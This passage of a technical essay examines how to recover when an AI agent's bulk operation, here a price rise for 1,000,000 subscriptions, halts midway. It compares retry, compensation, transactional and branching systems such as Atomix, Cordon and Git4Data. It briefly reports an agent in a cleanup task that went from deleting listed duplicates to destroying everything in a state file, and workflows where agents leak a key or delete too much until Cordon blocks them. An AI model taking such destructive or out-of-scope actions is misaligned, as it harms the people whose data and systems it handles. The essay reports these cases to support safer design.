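The 53.33% average is largely a result of the retry rule, since the software repeated calls automatically. It shows what happens when a harness resumes without checking, and is weaker evidence of what a model would decide for itself. The average also depends heavily on which workflows the benchmark includes, because there are only 12 and five of them produced a duplicate in every run with naive retry.

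A second follow-up is closer to the halt in slice 38. On four workflows with several parts, the same two newer models met a fault before the change, in the middle of it, or after it:

| Method | Recovered, fault before the change | Fault in the middle | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
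| Check first, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Resuming unchanged is reasonable when nothing has happened yet. If the change was completed but the reply was lost, the agent does much better if it checks before resuming. A half-finished change usually needs a repair, which none of the methods in this test provided. For half-finished changes, checking first worked in only one of the four workflows, a software deployment, where the agent could see that the new service already existed and then redirected the traffic. In another workflow, an interrupted command had left a lock file behind, and every further attempt failed because nothing removed it.

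The price rise should be easier, because each subscription's update is a separate write that has either happened or not. The comparison is closer for operations that take several steps per item, such as moving a customer's files and then updating their address.

UndoBench doesn't test undoing, despite its name. Sah and colleagues left out compensations and checkpoint restores, partly because the agents had no inverse actions available, and they did not inject faults during a rollback. Its results therefore apply to continuing an operation after a halt, and we can't tell from them whether agents would do better by rolling back.

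### Who should decide?

The company could fix the decision before slice 1, or leave it to a person or agent after the halt.

Making this choice in advance saves time, which matters when losses grow by the minute, and keeps people from improvising under pressure. It also protects against an agent that has lost track of what it did. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) gave four models planning problems and then changed the circumstances partway through. In one problem, Pat had collected two friends from the airport by 12:50 and was driving them to a wedding when a traffic alert came at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leaving the wedding venue for the airport at 1:05, as if the earlier trip had never happened. An agent that similarly lost track of what it had done to slice 38 could produce a plan that seems sensible but doesn't match the actual state of the database.

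SagaLLM prepares compensations, which are actions that reverse earlier ones, and lets agents plan around them. For each action, the system stores its inputs and results, its compensation, what that compensation requires, and which other actions depend on the original action. If a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel booking that depended on it, and an agent replans only that part of the trip. Separate agents, each with a very short context, check the new plan against the original constraints.

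The evidence for this design is thin. Chang and Geng ran the tests in March 2025 on models that are now old, and they present individual schedules without success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also got everybody to the wedding on time. The problems involved no real bookings, so the tests don't show that the compensations work. Even without these tests, the practical lesson that a replanning agent should start from a log it can't rewrite is sound.

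One reason to decide after a halt is that nobody can foresee every halt. Microsoft describes a customer who has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. A fixed rule would cancel the flights, but most travellers would rather stay at another hotel. Microsoft recommends automatic compensation for clear, low-risk cases and a pause for a person to decide when the situation is ambiguous or the stakes are high. Leaving the decision to an agent is riskier. In the DataTalks.Club cleanup, for example, the agent switched from deleting listed duplicates to destroying everything in a state file.

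The two approaches fit together if the company writes rules for the halts it can foresee and names a person for the rest. For the price rise, the rules might be:

| What the harness finds | What it does by itself | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A crash or spend limit, and a sample of new prices is correct | Resumes from the ledger under a new run number | Nobody needs to |
| A wrong price in the sample | Holds, and suspends invoices for changed subscriptions | The manager responsible for prices |
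| An approval that has lapsed | Holds | The person who gave the approval |
| During a rollback, a subscription that no longer matches what run 7 wrote | Leaves it alone and lists it | A support worker |
| Anything else | Holds, and suspends any invoices that would be wrong | The manager responsible for prices |

Between the halt and the decision, an agent can compare the sample, count the customers who have changed plan, estimate the refunds and draft a repair. The harness should still block a rollback until the named person approves it, because undoing 374,201 price changes is as large an operation as the one that halted.

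## Can agents be given all-or-nothing transactions?

When an agent's changes take effect one at a time, someone has to choose between finishing and undoing a halted operation. Several research systems try to avoid this choice by holding back the agent's changes and messages, checking them together, and then releasing all or none of them. If the agent halts before the release, none of its changes have reached the live system.

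Trofimov and Novikov give an example of what this could prevent. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the total €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the traveller still has to pay for the non-refundable flight. If the harness had held both bookings back, it could have added up the prices before paying for either.

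### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that records what a call reads and changes. A transaction has four steps:

1. The agent calls its tools. Atomix lets reversible actions, such as a hotel reservation, run at once. It holds back irreversible ones, such as an email, and tells the agent that they are queued.
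2. The harness seals the transaction, which means that it can't add any more reads or changes.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If other work has meanwhile changed something the agent had read, Atomix aborts the transaction and tries again.
4. Atomix releases the held actions and accepts the reversible ones as final. If the transaction aborts instead, it discards the held actions and compensates for the others.

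The main test used 30 simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, and each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of the 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover changes. It completed 16 when restoring a checkpoint and replaying, and between 0 and 2 with each of six other methods. So this test doesn't show that transactions recover better than checkpoints.

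The difference appeared with emails. Mohammadi and colleagues aborted 500 transactions that included an email and counted how many emails went out anyway:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 of 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 of 500 |
| No transactions | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

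Two older methods also sent none, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the competitors for the comparison, so a finished product might do better. The last row is a warning for anyone who writes adapters, because Atomix relies on the adapters to classify each tool correctly.

The class matters even more for the price rise. Price changes are reversible, so Atomix would normally send them to the billing service at once and hold back only the emails. If the run halted in slice 38, some prices would be $10.00 and others $11.00 until Atomix had undone the changes.

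### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of what an agent does. It applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read but nobody else sees. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole, writes a manifest (a list of everything it is about to change), moves the file changes into place and sends the contents of the outbox.

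The check covers how the agent arrived at each action. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log, and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each call looks reasonable alone, but together they could send the key to everyone in the chat. Cordon records that the message came from the log, so it can block the message.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and without protection the agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Existing kinds of defence stopped the action in time in 14 workflows, and Cordon did so in all 45. But Cordon's designers also designed the workflows, basing them on the risks it was built to detect. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

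In one of the risky workflows, Cordon blocked a cleanup command because it deleted more files than a limit allowed. A similar limit on database changes would block a legitimate price rise for 1,000,000 customers. The company would have to approve the saved list in advance, and the limit would then block any changes not on that list.

Cordon also has rules for a crash during the transaction:

| When the crash happens | What Cordon does |
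|---|---|
| Before any command has run | Aborts |
| While a command is running | Leaves the case for a person to review |
| During the check | Repeats the check |
| After writing the manifest | Finishes the file changes if they still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| After sending an outside action | Does not send it again, unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed |

In 15 trials, Cordon removed every trace of failed changes to local files, and the agent could continue each time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores new files. Cordon can't roll back tool changes that it can't observe, and it either blocks the tools that make them or records that they ran.

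### Agentic Transaction

Databases traditionally promise four things, known by the initials ACID. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, adapt them to agents:

| Guarantee | In a database | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes take effect, or none | A step's results count only if they pass a check, and otherwise the agent tries again |
| Consistency | Changes respect the database's rules | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if the steps vary |
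| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't disturb each other | Failed attempts stay out of the agent's files and memory |
| Durability | Finished changes survive a crash | Results and their history survive outside the conversation |

The check estimates whether the agent's code is based on the evidence the agent has gathered. A small language model calculates how probable the code is with and without that evidence. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again, up to two times. A price rise doesn't need this estimate, because a program can test exactly whether each new price is 1.1 times the old one.

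Sun and colleagues tested their agent on 104 data analysis tasks. It scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model, but took more than twice as many coding steps. A stronger model narrowed the gap to 77.4% versus 74.2%. On the environmental tasks, the agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later ones. This suggests that a resumed agent might also do better if it can't see what its earlier attempts left behind. But the agent only analysed files, so the test doesn't show that an agent can make all-or-nothing changes to an outside system.

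### Working on a branch

Programmers often change a separate branch of their code and merge it into the main version when it is ready. Bauplan, a data company, applies the same method to a lakehouse, a store of large tables that companies use for analysis. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) explains that the method is needed because, although a lakehouse can update one table atomically, a typical job updates several in turn. If the third update fails, a report may combine new figures from the first two tables with old figures from the third.

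In Bauplan, according to Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, each job therefore does the following:

1. It creates a temporary branch of the data.
2. It writes all its tables there.
3. It runs tests on the results.
4. If nothing has failed, it merges the branch into the live data in one step and deletes the branch.

If the job fails, the live data don't change, and the branch remains so someone can find the fault. The merge is quick because it changes only the catalogue, which lists the current version of each table. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that repairs a failed job this way. An ordinary program must approve the repaired branch before it can go live.

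However, a leftover branch can still cause half-finished work to go live. Sheng and colleagues found such a case using Alloy, a tool that searches for sequences of events that break a design. A job fails after its first table and leaves its branch behind. A second agent starts a new branch from there, does some unrelated work and merges it, which also makes the half-finished job live. In the price rise, an agent could pick up an abandoned branch with 374,200 new prices and publish them along with a corrected spelling. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but agents could then no longer reuse the finished part of the work.

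Bauplan's users create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports only about ten conflicts per 100,000 merges. That rate wouldn't apply to a billing system, where customers change their subscriptions all day. Programs generate Bauplan's tables, so conflicts occur only when two people change the same program at once. Sheng and colleagues consider the method less suitable for very frequent small updates.

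They also expect checking to become the bottleneck, since agents can produce branches faster than people can review them. Nobody can read 1,000,000 price changes, so a program would have to compare the price-rise branch with the approved list, and a person would review the totals and any exceptions.

### Merging a price rise into a live table

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds branches to an ordinary relational database. Branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 KB of storage, because the branch shares the original's data until one of them changes. A full copy took almost two minutes and 34 GB. However, the database must keep the old rows for as long as it keeps the snapshot the branch started from. Cordon's prototype would be a poor fit for data of this size, because it copies the working folder before running a command.

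Merging 1,000,000 changed rows took about 16 seconds in a single transaction, compared with nearly eight minutes for equivalent hand-written commands. If the agent applied the price increase on such a branch and stopped in slice 38, all 1,000,000 customers would still pay $10.00. The company could delete the branch or let another agent finish the update.

In that test, though, nobody changed the live table while the branch existed. The price rise takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and some customers will change their subscriptions in that time. Git4Data reports a conflict when both sides have changed the same row in different ways, and it offers three responses. FAIL cancels the whole merge, SKIP keeps the live row, and ACCEPT takes the row from the branch. Wrong results are in bold:

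| What the customer did during the run | Right result | SKIP | ACCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Moved to a $15.00 plan | New plan, $15.00 | New plan, $15.00 | **Old plan, $11.00** |
| Changed address | New address, $11.00 | **New address, $10.00** | **Old address, $11.00** |
| Cancelled | No subscription | No subscription | **Subscription restored at $11.00** |

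FAIL is safe but impractical, since a single change of address would block the price rise for everyone. ACCEPT silently undoes customers' own changes. SKIP is the best of the three because its only mistake is passing over some customers, and they are easy to find. They don't have the mark for run 7, so the company can list them after the merge and deal with them separately. The company could also keep prices in their own table, so that a new address no longer conflicts with a new price.

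An agent can still make mistakes on a branch. If it resumes carelessly and raises some prices twice, the branch will contain prices of $12.10, and the merge will publish them. But the company can check all 1,000,000 prices before it publishes them and charges anyone.

### When the release stops halfway

The company can create a branch only in a database it controls. In the running example, the prices are in a billing service that applies each write as soon as it arrives. The agent's software could hold back all 1,000,000 writes and check them, but it would then have to send them one by one. A halt in slice 38 would leave the same mixed state as before.

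Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When a transaction contains several irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one at a time. If a later action keeps failing after the first has been released, the result is a "partial commit". Atomix retries a few times, then stops and records what it has released. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software placed above the tools can prevent partial commits, because preventing them requires the receiving systems to cooperate.

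A system can support all-or-nothing changes by accepting each change in two steps. First it stores the change and guarantees that it will carry it out if told to. Later it receives a message to commit or cancel. If any of the systems involved can't give that guarantee, the sender cancels the change on all of them. Once all have given it, the sender can keep repeating "commit" until each has answered. Few agent tools offer this, and Trofimov and Novikov found that the standard hints in MCP can't express it. Some actions also can't wait for a commit. As they point out, an agent that negotiates has to send an offer before it can learn the other side's reaction.

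Holding the writes back helps even without such cooperation. If the agent halts while planning, nothing in the billing service has changed, and a mistake in the list can be found before any customer is charged wrongly. An ordinary program can then send the checked list, using a ledger and idempotency keys.

If the company controls the billing program, it can do better by making the release a single write. The tool stores each new price beside the old one, and one shared setting determines which the billing program uses. A halt in slice 38 leaves the setting unchanged, so every invoice is for $10.00. Once all the new prices are stored and checked, one write to the setting puts them all into effect. Bauplan does something similar when it merges by changing its catalogue. Every server must read the setting for each invoice, because a server with an outdated copy would keep charging the old price.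 Programs that change a customer's plan must also update both prices until the switch.

### One transaction per slice or one for the whole run

Suppose the company does control the database and can publish any group of price changes atomically. It could publish after each slice or once at the end:

| | One transaction per slice | One transaction for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| After a halt in slice 38 | 370,000 at $11.00 and 630,000 at $10.00 | All 1,000,000 at $10.00 |
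| Work lost if the unpublished changes disappear | About 50 seconds | About 75 minutes |
| Prices customers see during the run | A mixture for 3 hours and 20 minutes | Only old prices, then only new ones |
| What a check can cover before anything goes live | 10,000 prices | The whole list |
| Longest wait before a change goes live | 2 minutes | 3 hours and 20 minutes |

The last row determines how many conflicts to expect. Suppose customers change 300 subscriptions an hour. In 3 hours and 20 minutes they change about 1,000, and with one large transaction nearly all of these changes conflict with the price rise. With one transaction per slice, a change conflicts only if it affects a subscription in that slice during the two minutes the transaction runs. Customers change about 10 subscriptions in that time, and 1% of them, or 0.1, are in the slice. Over 100 slices, that makes about 10 conflicts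 instead of nearly 1,000.

Mohammadi and colleagues similarly recommend that an Atomix transaction cover one phase of an agent's work, rather than a single call or a whole long-running workflow. A long transaction would also hold up later ones that need the same records. Changes that customers make on the company's website don't pass through Atomix, so they wouldn't have to wait, but Atomix wouldn't detect any conflicts they cause.

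For the price rise, the company could combine the two approaches by checking the whole list once before anything goes live, then publishing one slice at a time, with all of a customer's subscriptions in the same slice. A halt would still leave two prices in the database, but no customer would have both, and every outcome would be known. If all customers must get the new price at the same moment, the single setting is better.

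### What users report

The evidence for these systems comes almost entirely from their designers' own tests. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) graded 26 harnesses for coding agents, 12 other agent runtimes and 12 research systems, including Atomix, on eight ways of recovering from trouble. It found no public reports of real use for 11 of the 12 research systems. The exception was AgentScope, a general framework whose developer had published an account of its use.

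For the harnesses and ordinary runtimes, the study found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure. The other 10 were unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's own changes | 15 | 1 |
| Approval or interruption by a person | 22 | 7 |
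| Logs used to diagnose and repair a run | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |

Of the other 26 reports on resuming, 13 described a partial recovery and 13 a failure. Some users could resume only after deleting old lock files by hand, and others lost their settings. Rollback often covered too little or too much. A Kilo Code user found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. An Aider user who undid a bad edit also lost their own unsaved work.

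These numbers are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was in GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks. Suppose resuming works 95% of the time, and users report one success in 1,000 but one failure in 10. Out of 10,000 attempts, there would be about 10 reports of success and 50 of failure, so about 16% of the reports would describe a success. Among the actual reports, the share of full recoveries is 15%. The reports are therefore compatible with mechanisms that nearly always work and with ones that rarely do.

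Comparing the mechanisms is a little safer, but the bias may differ between them. None of the 25 reports about logs described an outright failure, perhaps because people who write a detailed report have usually found the cause in a log. The reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Two AI models did the initial grading and agreed on 298 of 400 grades for the mechanisms. Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade, but no second person checked them independently.

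The clearest gap between research and practice is compensation, meaning actions that undo an agent's effects on outside systems. Three of the research systems tested it, but none of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offers it. Two of the 38, Langflow and Letta, can clean up their own internal records when a later step fails, but that cleanup wouldn't undo an outside effect such as a customer's payment. A company that wants to undo an agent's price changes therefore has to write the code for that itself.

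*Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents' memory and other lasting state, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, while Hapuarachchi found that 34 of the 38 harnesses and runtimes at least document one. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because many of the surveyed works, such as tests of recall, have no reason to include rollback. The survey's count also combines three different abilities: restoring an agent's stored facts, undoing a half-finished workflow, and reversing an effect in the outside world. The last is the rarest, according to the survey. Harnesses usually offer something closer to the first, since they restore the agent's own files and history. In the price rise, restoring those would leave all 374,201 new prices in the billing service.
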